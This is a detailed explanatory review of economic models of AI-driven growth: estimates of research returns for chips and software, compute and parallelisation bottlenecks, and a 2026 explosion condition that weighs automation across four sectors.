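The recent data are not good enough to replace the historical estimate of r = 5. They are consistent with that estimate for AI chips if the effort behind those chips did not grow much faster than 8% a year, but they are hard to reconcile with it for general-purpose processors. For transistor density, an r of 5 would be far too high if density really takes ten years to double.

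### How much room is left

All these estimates assume that β stays constant, but chips cannot improve forever. A processor turns the energy it uses into heat, and heat usually limits how fast it can run, so a limit on energy efficiency also limits performance. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the efficiency limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in today's processors. They added up the energy a chip would still need if engineers had optimised it as far as possible, including the energy lost in the wires between transistors. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

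At the pace Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, AI chips would reach the efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues in about 16 years, or around 2039. Ho and colleagues aimed to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. At the same pace, chips would reach a limit of 20 times the efficiency of 2023 in about nine years, and a limit of 2,000 times in about 23. Faster research, including research by AI, would bring the date forward.

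With β at 0.2, a 200-fold improvement would make research only about 2.9 times less productive. But β cannot stay at 0.2 close to the limit, where even a very large research effort would achieve almost nothing. It has to rise before then, and data from a period of steady progress do not show when. Research could remain almost as productive as before until the last few doublings, or it could become steadily harder from now on.

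A technology other than CMOS could be much more energy-efficient. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures per calculation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so efficiency could rise about three-million-fold, as much as transistor counts rose between 1971 and 2014. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed this limit. But nobody knows how much research it would take to replace CMOS, and the record of improving CMOS is weak evidence of the amount.

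Energy is also only part of the cost of computation. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites Cotra's 2020 estimate that the price of computation will level off after falling about a million-fold. That estimate includes gains from smaller transistors, more specialised chips, and savings in how the industry produces and sells chips.

Earlier predictions of the imminent end of Moore's law were premature, and Bloom and colleagues remark that there always seems to be talk of a slowdown. Kressel argues that progress is moving from smaller transistors to other improvements, such as three-dimensional structures, packages that place memory closer to the processor, and optical links between chips. These could keep r high for computation even as it falls for density. How much they can add is uncertain, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* still calls it too speculative to say whether stacking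 circuits in three dimensions will bring very large gains.

Forethought tries to account for falling returns in its estimate of r. It starts from the value of 3 for human mental work and doubles it to 6, because better chips can be used to train more capable AI as well as to run more copies. It then lowers r to about 4 because the easier discoveries come first, and by a further, unspecified amount because of physical limits. Forethought concludes that r is still "comfortably above 1", and puts the chance that automated chip research alone would keep accelerating at roughly 65%. The doubling is the weakest step, since there is no good measure of how much extra research a more capable AI can do. Without it, the same allowance for harder discoveries lowers r from 3 to 2, and physical limits would reduce it further.

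## Returns to research in software

Software improves when a program can do the same work with less computation. If a new version needs half as many calculations to reach the same result, its efficiency has doubled, and the user gains as much as from a computer twice as fast. But this efficiency is harder to measure than the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers have to choose a task and a level of performance, then work out how much computation older and newer programs need to reach it. The savings vary from task to task, and a new method may save a lot of computation on large problems but almost none on small ones.

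### Chess and other established fields

The most detailed estimate of r for software comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that Erdil and colleagues followed from 2013 to 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's shared testing platform, rather than by the number of people working on it. Their best fit has a β of 0.476, meaning that each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency made further research about 28% less productive, and a λ of 0.392, meaning that doubling the number of tests sped up progress by about 31%. The resulting r is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be slightly above one.

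Dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of the number of tests (23%) gives 2.4. This shortcut is valid only under balanced growth, and Stockfish was improving faster than the growth in testing could sustain. With the fitted values, more testing raised the growth rate by about 9% a year, while the increasing difficulty of research lowered it by about 26%. If testing kept growing at 23% a year, the fitted law implies that efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19%.

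Erdil and colleagues call their evidence weak. They can reject the hypothesis that testing has no effect on progress (p = 0.004), though they could not do so for research effort in the US economy (p = 0.13). But when they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and predicted the rest, including the amount of testing improved the predictions only slightly. Developers may also run more tests when chess research looks promising, in which case the estimate mixes cause and effect. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to separate the two.

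For four other fields, the data give only an average rate of progress, and research effort is measured by the number of people publishing papers. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and the efficiency figure measures how much practice it needs rather than how much computation.

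| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

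One average cannot determine both β and λ, so Erdil and colleagues started from a wide range of possible values, with a 90% interval for r from about 0.03 to 37, and used the average to narrow it. The results depend partly on these starting assumptions, which tend to attribute slow progress to diminishing returns. They also imply that λ is above one in all four fields, so that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is hard to believe.

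Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and the data behind it are no better than the data behind the other intervals. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining the usual doubling time of Moore's law, also two years, with a study's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, applied the same method to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest.

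A count of papers about language leaves out relevant work from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses "residual connections", which let information skip past parts of the network. This idea owes a lot to work on computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would make the count too high, because many of them have nothing to do with language.

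Cunningham and colleagues use data on AI companies instead. They measure progress with a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and others that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. They estimate that research effort also triples each year, because staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Since progress and effort grow at the same rate, their estimate of r is exactly one.

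Fairly small changes to these figures move r away from one. The threefold gain covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which would give r values of 1.1 and 2.1 if effort tripled each year. If effort only doubled each year, threefold progress would imply an r of 1.6. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the work of Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson as evidence that ideas for better software get harder to find.

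Company data are also incomplete, because OpenAI's researchers draw on work from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than at AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill add that academic ideas may contribute little, because it is often unclear whether they work in the largest models.

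Effort may also be growing much faster now than when these estimates were made. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this increase because their figure for progress dates from 2024.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, while the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

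Counting only people makes r too high when computing power grows faster than staff. At OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, according to Ho and Whitfill, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. If only people count as effort, r is 1.3. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing, and giving computing that weight lowers r to 0.96.

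A more serious problem is that once AI does the research, better software would let the same computers run more AI researchers but would not add computers for their experiments. In the past, people and computing power grew together, so historical estimates of r measure the returns to increasing both. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds and stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three, which puts all their estimates below one. Even an r of 1.9 becomes about 0.6. With a fixed stock of computers, software progress would speed up only if the historical r were above three.

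Dividing by three assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by designing them better. If they can't, adding researchers eventually achieves nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace computing power, but their answer depends on how large experiments need to be. Researchers can replace computing power fairly easily if small experiments are enough, but they are of little use without more of it if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

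Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this question is mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments and may get better at it. More efficient software could also let the same computers run more experiments, in which case dividing by three is too pessimistic.

The chess estimate avoids part of this problem because it measures effort by the number of tests. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much more a larger team could achieve with the same number of tests.

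### Progress that depends on scale

The measure of progress is also in doubt. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this gain. They trained small language models without individual improvements and measured how much more computation the models needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate savings, so some of the improvements overlap.

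Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the remaining gain appears only in larger training runs. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grows with the amount of computation. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for how much data to use with a model of a given size cut it by another factor of 3.7, and the other improvements cut it by a factor of 2.6.

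The total gain is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the new design and the new rule for data, whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. For small runs, the gain could be only about 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law. So for small models, chips may have improved faster than software over this period, even though people usually think software improves much faster.

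A 3,360-fold gain over the period is about 2.1-fold a year. Using this figure instead of threefold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lowers r from 1 to about 0.7.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older program serves as the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network at a time. Suppose a company trains a larger one every year. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same scale grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so progress measured against the transformer is zero. The same sequence of models can therefore give a measured r of zero or well above zero.

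If much of the past gain came from using existing inventions at a larger scale, that gain would not continue on a fixed stock of computers, however many AI researchers worked on it. New inventions could also become harder to find, because an idea that works well only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large training runs, but suggest this may be because researchers expected computing power to keep growing and so looked for methods that work at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

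The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments on small models, and a small error in the trend becomes a large one over such a distance. The transformers and LSTMs tested had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though these models also cost more to run.

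### Work that has to happen in sequence

Full automation could increase the number of researchers far beyond the historical data. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people today. The law of motion allows for crowding through λ, but it assumes that every doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a field has a hundred researchers or a hundred million. Ho and Whitfill point out that this implies enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

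In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use at once. A factory can double its output by doubling all its inputs and repeating the same work. But a second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing, so additional researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. In Trammell's example of a factory that makes robots, no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

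AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in every training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Researchers can't avoid the wait by trying every possible setting of a model's parameters at once, because there are too many. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter could take only two values. A large group of AI researchers also has to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

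Better tools, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once, can raise the ceiling. Growth after automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, an r above one still leads to explosive growth. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above one therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, although an r below one still rules one out on fixed inputs.

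Trammell gives no estimate of how fast the ceiling rises and notes that hardly anyone has studied it. He thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than the ceiling did, which would explain why we can learn so little about the ceiling from historical data. AI researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. He expects this to produce a large one-time gain, after which the ceiling could limit progress again. But copies of the same system tend to share biases, so their ideas currently vary less than those of a human team of the same size.

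Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, in a fixed period. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Agents found cheap ways to speed up NanoGPT's training at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people continued to find improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. This shows that additional spending on AI research can quickly stop producing gains, but it doesn't settle Trammell's question, because the test varied spending rather than the number of agents working at once, and the agents may have run out of ideas they were able to find.

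### Why the exact value matters

Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of one, the value above which fully automated research would speed up. Suppose λ is one, AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back. Once software had become about a thousand times as efficient, progress would be less than a quarter as fast as at the start if r were 0.825, about three times as fast if r were 1.2, and about 27 times as fast if r were 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

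Even a reliable r above one for efficiency might not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates separate returns for efficiency, which increases the amount of AI labour, and for capability, which determines how far research can go before the remaining human work holds it back. If the return on capability is below one, adding more AI researchers eventually stops helping, because people still have to do part of the work.

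The historical estimate for chips leaves much more room for error. If an estimated r of 5 were three times too high, the true value would still be above one, while an error of 20% is enough to move several of the software estimates across that threshold.

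## What happens when AI does part of the research

An r above one guarantees accelerating progress only in a field where AI does all the research. That fully automated case also assumed a fixed hardware budget. Today, people still do part of the research, and the stock of AI chips grows every year. The growth model that Davidson and colleagues published in May 2026 allows for both partial automation and a growing stock of chips. In this model, AI does some share of the work in four sectors: software research, chip research, the general research that raises TFP, and the production of goods and services. The model gives a condition for how large those shares must be for growth to become explosive.

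### Dividing the work into tasks

The model divides the work in each sector into many tasks. In research, these might include reading earlier work, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. AI does a fraction f of the tasks, called the automated share, and people do the rest.

Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks and AI does two of them, so f is 0.2. Doubling the amount of AI labour doubles the work done on those two tasks and leaves the other eight as they were. How much this helps depends on how well more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the tasks together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. In this example each power is one-tenth, so doubling two of the tasks raises the total by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15%. The general formula is:

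effective research labour = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

Effective research labour then takes the place of research effort, E, in the law of motion.

In this formula, enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people, so no task is a strict bottleneck. Every task still needs some labour, because a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. The amount of AI labour needed depends heavily on f. With the number of people fixed, doubling effective research labour takes four times as much AI labour if f is 0.5, 32 times as much if f is 0.2, and about 1,000 times as much if f is 0.1. If the tasks left to people limited the total more strictly than the formula assumes, additional AI labour would achieve much less.

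The exponent on a task equals its share of spending, so f is a share of costs rather than of hours or the number of tasks. An f of 0.2 means AI has taken over tasks that make up a fifth of the sector's spending on labour. A task that takes many hours but is poorly paid adds little to f.

### Why machines change the dynamics

Replacing people with machines matters because output affects the number of machines much more than the number of people. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy illustrates this with a scale of technology on which each step is a tenfold increase in the energy a civilisation can use. Each step takes twice as much inventing as the last. If everyone is an inventor and the population doubles every century, people climb one step per century. Faster progress does not produce more inventors, so the pace never increases.

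If robots do all the inventing, and each step makes the economy rich enough to build ten times as many robots, then each step takes a fifth as long as the last. Inventing still gets twice as hard each time, but ten times as many robots work on it. If one step takes a century, the next takes twenty years, the one after that four years, and the next less than one.

The human population may once have grown in a similar way. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that the equations for automated research also describe a world in which population grows in proportion to output. The economist Michael Kremer used this kind of model in 1993 to explain why population growth sped up over most of the last million years, when more food meant more surviving children. In modern times, birth rates stopped rising with income. With AI,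 labour would again grow with output, but only for the tasks that AI can do.

### How AI labour feeds back into itself

AI labour is the amount of computing hardware times the efficiency of the software. Hardware accumulates like other machinery, because the economy spends part of its output on new chips each year while old ones wear out. The amount of computing power this spending buys depends on hardware quality:

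new computing power = spending on chips × hardware quality

AI labour can therefore grow through better software, better chips or more spending, and each can lead to further growth.

As in the fully automated case, more efficient software supplies more AI labour for software research, and better chips supply more for chip research. The software loop needs no new hardware, but a better chip design adds no AI labour until someone makes and buys the chips.

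Progress in each field also helps research in the other. A 1% improvement in either software or chips gives both fields 1% more AI labour. Software research could therefore speed up even if software were improving slowly, provided that chips were improving quickly. Together these connections make up the technological feedback loop.

The economic feedback loop works through spending on chips. When AI does some of the work of producing goods and services, more AI labour raises output, which pays for more chips. AI labour also contributes to general research, which helps to raise TFP, and higher TFP increases output and so the budget for chips.

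A weaker form of the economic loop exists without AI. Higher output pays for more machines, which produce more output. As Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, diminishing returns keep this loop from causing explosive growth, because each additional machine adds less output when the number of workers is fixed. In the automated economy, growth becomes explosive when a dollar spent on running AI eventually brings back more than a dollar of output.

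### Adding up the loops

The explosion condition follows from adding growth rates round the loops. Suppose the population is constant, the economy invests a fixed share of its output in chips and other machines, and each sector gets a fixed share of the AI labour. In steady growth the stock of chips grows as fast as the amount of computing power bought each year, so:

growth of AI labour = growth of software + growth of hardware quality + growth of output

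Each term on the right depends in turn on AI labour. Effective research labour in software grows at f(software) times the growth rate of AI labour, because the number of people is not changing. In steady growth a technology improves at r times the growth rate of the effort behind it. This gives:

growth of software = f(software) × r(software) × growth of AI labour

The equations for hardware quality and TFP have the same form. Output takes one more step, because it depends on TFP, labour and machines. The weight of labour in production is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and machines have the remaining weight:

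growth of output = growth of TFP + labour share × f(output) × growth of AI labour + (1 − labour share) × growth of machines

Machines grow as fast as output because they are bought with a fixed share of it. Replacing the growth of machines with the growth of output and solving gives:

growth of output = f(output) × growth of AI labour + growth of TFP / labour share

Dividing TFP growth by the labour share accounts for the extra machines that firms buy when productivity rises. If the labour share is 60%, a 1% rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 1.7%.

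Putting everything back into the equation for AI labour leaves the growth of AI labour on both sides. On the right, it is multiplied by the sum of four terms, one for each sector. Growth is explosive if this sum is greater than one:

f(output) + f(software) × r(software) + f(chips) × r(chips) + f(general research) × r(TFP) / labour share > 1

The sum is the percentage by which a 1% increase in AI labour eventually raises AI labour again, through better software, better chips and higher output. If the sum is 0.6, the first 1% adds another 0.6%, which adds 0.36%, and the additions shrink towards zero. If the sum is 1.2, the first 1% adds 1.2%, which adds 1.44%, and the additions grow without limit.

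The threshold for fully automated software research is a special case. If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the other three terms are zero, so r(software) must be greater than one. An r(software) of 0.8 would be too low if only software research were automated, but it would be enough if the other three terms added up to more than 0.2. No sector has to cross the threshold by itself, and not every sector needs automation, since a sector without it adds zero.

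The feedback loop in general research is weak because r for TFP is so low. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machines do all of this research but people remain essential in production. In their simplified version, with an r of about one-third, TFP growth would rise by 50%, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, but would not become explosive.

The production term has no r because AI labour raises output directly. This term would reach one on its own only if AI did every production task. Production would then no longer need people, and Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that steady technological progress would be enough to make the growth rate rise forever. The growth rate would not become infinite at any particular date, though, unless technological progress also sped up.

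### Why the effect is small at first

If people do all the work, long-run growth in the model depends on population growth. Automation multiplies this growth, because each increase in AI labour returns in part, and then part of that part returns. The increases form the series 1 + x + x² + x³ and so on, where x is the sum of the four terms. As long as x is below one, the total is:

1 / (1 − x)

Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 increases this multiplier by an eighth, from 1.11 to 1.25, whereas raising x from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, from 5 to 10.

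A made-up economy shows the effect on output growth. In it, r is 1 for software, 2.5 for chips and 0.3 for TFP, the labour share is 60%, and the population grows by 1% a year. If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the sum of the four terms is five times that share, and the threshold is 20%.

| Share of tasks AI does in every sector | Long-run growth of output per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
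| 5% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 15% | 5.1% |
| 18% | 12.3% |
| 19% | 24.3% |
| 20% | no steady rate |

The first five percentage points of automation add less than half a point to growth. Going from 18% to 19% adds 12 points. (The calculation includes the small loss from having people do fewer of the tasks, which reduces the contribution of population growth.)

With the returns that Davidson and colleagues take from the literature, automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles output growth and automating 13% makes it explosive. An economy whose growth had doubled would therefore already have most of the automation needed for explosive growth. This also makes the model hard to test. If growth has hardly changed, AI may be having little effect, or automation may be advancing but still be below the level at which growth rises sharply.

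The growth rates in the table are also long-run rates. Growth approaches them gradually after automation rises, because chips, machines and discoveries take time to accumulate, and the adjustment is especially slow close to the threshold. Even just above the threshold, growth could take many decades to become dramatic.

### Any number of sectors

The four-term condition is a special case of a result that Davidson and colleagues prove for a network of research fields. They arrange the strengths of the spillovers between fields in a matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each field. Growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is greater than one. When improvements pass through the network repeatedly, they settle into fixed proportions to one another, and the largest eigenvalue is the factor by which they all then grow on each pass.

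An example with only two sectors, software and chips, shows how this works. In this example, spending on chips is fixed, and each entry in the table is the eventual percentage gain in a technology from a 1% improvement in software or chips.

| | Gain from 1% better software | Gain from 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Chips | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Neither field could keep accelerating alone, because a 1% improvement would lead to a further gain of only 0.6%, then 0.36%. But if both improve by 1%, each gains 0.6% from its own progress and 0.6% from the other's, for a total of 1.2%, and then 1.44% in the next round. The largest eigenvalue is 1.2, which is above 1, so growth is explosive.

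In this example the eigenvalue is the sum of the two fields' own loops, 0.6 + 0.6. This is because software and chips affect research only by increasing AI labour, which makes the entries within each row equal. The condition for the whole economy is a simple sum for the same reason.

When fields help each other in more specific ways, the entries differ and simple addition no longer works. Two fields whose own loops are both below one still produce explosive growth if

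(effect of A on B) × (effect of B on A) > (1 − A's own loop) × (1 − B's own loop)

Suppose each field's own loop has a strength of 0.5, so the right side is 0.25. If a 1% advance in field A improves field B by 1.5%, and a 1% advance in B improves A by 0.2%, the left side is 0.3 and growth is explosive. If a 1% advance in B improves A by only 0.1%, the left side is 0.15 and growth settles down.

A spillover in one direction, however large, adds nothing to the left side if the effect in the other direction is zero. For example, materials science helps chip companies make better chips, but this contributes to an explosion only if better chips also speed up materials science. They could do so by running simulations or supplying AI labour for the research.

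### Earlier models

The task model goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over from workers. Zeira's model does not automate research, but the number of machines still grows because some output is used to build more of them. In the version that Aghion and colleagues present, income per person grows at the rate of technological progress divided by one minus the share of tasks that machines do. If technology improves by 1% a year, income grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, by 2% when they do half, and by 10% when they do nine-tenths.

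This prediction does not fit the historical record well. Machines have been taking over tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines should have risen, but in the United States both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues discuss two possible reasons. New tasks for people may have appeared as fast as machines took over old ones, or the tasks that remained with people may have held the economy back more than a Cobb-Douglas function allows.

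Both are reasons to be careful with the 2026 model, which relies on the same function. If people keep finding new work that AI can't do, f could stay the same even as AI takes over many existing tasks. Trammell and Korinek doubt this can go on forever. They argue that human abilities are limited, and that a machine with all of them could also do any new task a person could. But this argument concerns very capable AI, and the explosion condition is most interesting because it might be met while f is still low. At that stage the past is a better guide, and past automation did not speed up growth the way Zeira's model predicts.

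Aghion and colleagues extended Zeira's approach from production to research in 2019. They showed that growth can become explosive even if people still do some of the tasks in both, provided that the combination of tasks is Cobb-Douglas. Their model has one general technology and one kind of machine. In the terms used here, their condition is:

f(output) + f(general research) × r(TFP) / labour share > 1

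This is the 2026 condition without the terms for software and chips. The two terms make a large difference because r is much higher in those fields than for TFP.

The 2019 condition was right, but its published proof contained an error. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, then published a shorter one that he had obtained from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The proof measures technology and machines in new units, a and k, chosen so that neither one's level directly holds back its own growth. Leaving aside wear and tear, what remains is a pair of simple equations:

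yearly increase in a = constant × k^m

yearly increase in k = constant × a^n

Growth is explosive if m × n is greater than one. Jones's note calls this product the "loop gain", the strength of one full cycle from technology to machines and back. The note also explains that wear and tear does not change the threshold, because the losses rise only in proportion to k, while above the threshold the gains eventually rise faster.

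Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, ten times the usual rate since 1900. His 2023 compute-centric model treated hardware and software as separate technologies and simulated how AI takes over more tasks as companies train systems with more computing power. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), an early presentation of the 2026 model, combined this separation with the equations of growth theory.

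Simulations can include much more detail than a formula. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE, a large computational model built to bring together the views of economists and AI practitioners. But with so many parts, it can be hard to tell which assumption is responsible for a result. The 2026 condition is less detailed but clearer. Anyone who thinks r for chips is 2 instead of 5 can put in the new number and see how the result changes.

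The explosion condition mainly leaves out how automation spreads. It gives the outcome if f stays at a given value, whereas in the 2023 simulation f rises as AI improves, which is itself a feedback loop. Holding f fixed makes the condition conservative in this respect, since an economy below the threshold today could cross it later as AI learned to do more tasks.

### Incentives, resources and the shape of the curve

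The model may also make explosive growth look easier than it is, because it assumes the economy keeps devoting the same shares of its resources to research and investment however fast technology changes. But a company pays for research because it expects to profit from the result until a competitor produces something better. If AI speeds up the arrival of better products, each one earns money for a shorter time. Aghion and colleagues analyse a case in which each innovation has two stages, one that machines can do and one that needs people. As the machine stage becomes nearly instant, the reward for the human stage falls towards zero, companies stop paying for it, and growth fades.

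That result depends on new inventions quickly replacing old ones and on nobody else paying for research. Governments could fund it, and a company that owned several generations of a product would lose less when a new one replaced the old. Still, the explosion condition shows only what research could achieve if funding continued, not that investors would want to keep providing it.

The model also leaves out land, energy and minerals, whose supply is harder to increase than that of chips. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources account for less than 5% of income. If they account for 5%, labour for 60% and machines for 35%, higher output adds slightly less to further growth, and the production term in the condition falls from f to about 0.92f. The term for general research falls by the same proportion, while the terms for software and chips do not change. So resources hardly move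 the threshold at first. They could matter much more later, if AI labour and machines became so plentiful that resources were the main thing in short supply.

Because the law of motion uses powers, such as A^(−β), any growth that keeps accelerating in it reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that if the yearly increase in a technology is proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A, the growth rate rises forever but the technology is finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord thinks such cases are rare in this simple setting, because even mild diminishing returns would rule them out. But they are a reason to treat the condition as a test of whether growth would speed up, and to put less weight on the prediction that technology becomes infinite.

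## Why automating chip research counts for most in the model

The explosion condition becomes a simple test once each r has a value. Davidson and colleagues take r for chips and for TFP from Bloom and colleagues. For software they use the estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. This gives chip research a weight of 5 and software research a weight of about 1. Producing output also has a weight of 1, because AI labour raises output directly. General research has a weight of 0.53, which is its r of 0.32 divided by a labour share of 60%. Growth is explosive if

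5 × f(chips) + f(software) + f(output) + 0.53 × f(general research) > 1

Each percentage point of chip research that AI takes over adds 0.05 to the sum, while a point of software research or production adds 0.01. If AI does the same share of tasks in several sectors and none in the others, the threshold is one divided by the total weight of those several sectors.

| Sectors with automation | Sum of weights | Share of tasks AI must do |
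|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| Software research | about 1 | about 100% |
| Producing output | 1 | 100% |
| General research | 0.53 | not enough even at 100% |
| Chip and software research | 6 | 17% |
| Software research and producing output | 2 | 50% |
| All except chip research | 2.53 | 40% |
| All four | 7.53 | 13% |

At exactly these shares the sum is one, and growth becomes explosive just above them. Software research and production can't be automated beyond 100%, so fully automating either one alone brings the model to the threshold but not past it. When AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, chip research accounts for two-thirds of the sum. If chip research is not automated, the share needed to reach the threshold rises from 13% to 40%.

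In their article for general readers, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a chip research task has about ten times the effect of automating a production task, but the weights give a ratio of five. Ten is close to 9.4, the ratio between chip research and general research, so the article may have used the wrong comparison.

### A mixed case

Automation probably won't advance evenly across sectors, because AI companies plan to use their models to develop the next ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore simulated an economy in which AI does all the software research but only 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors.

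| Sector | Automated share | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Producing output | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| General research | 5% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 1.33 |

The total is well above one, and in the simulation growth becomes infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues present this as an illustration and note that it leaves out bottlenecks from tasks AI cannot do.

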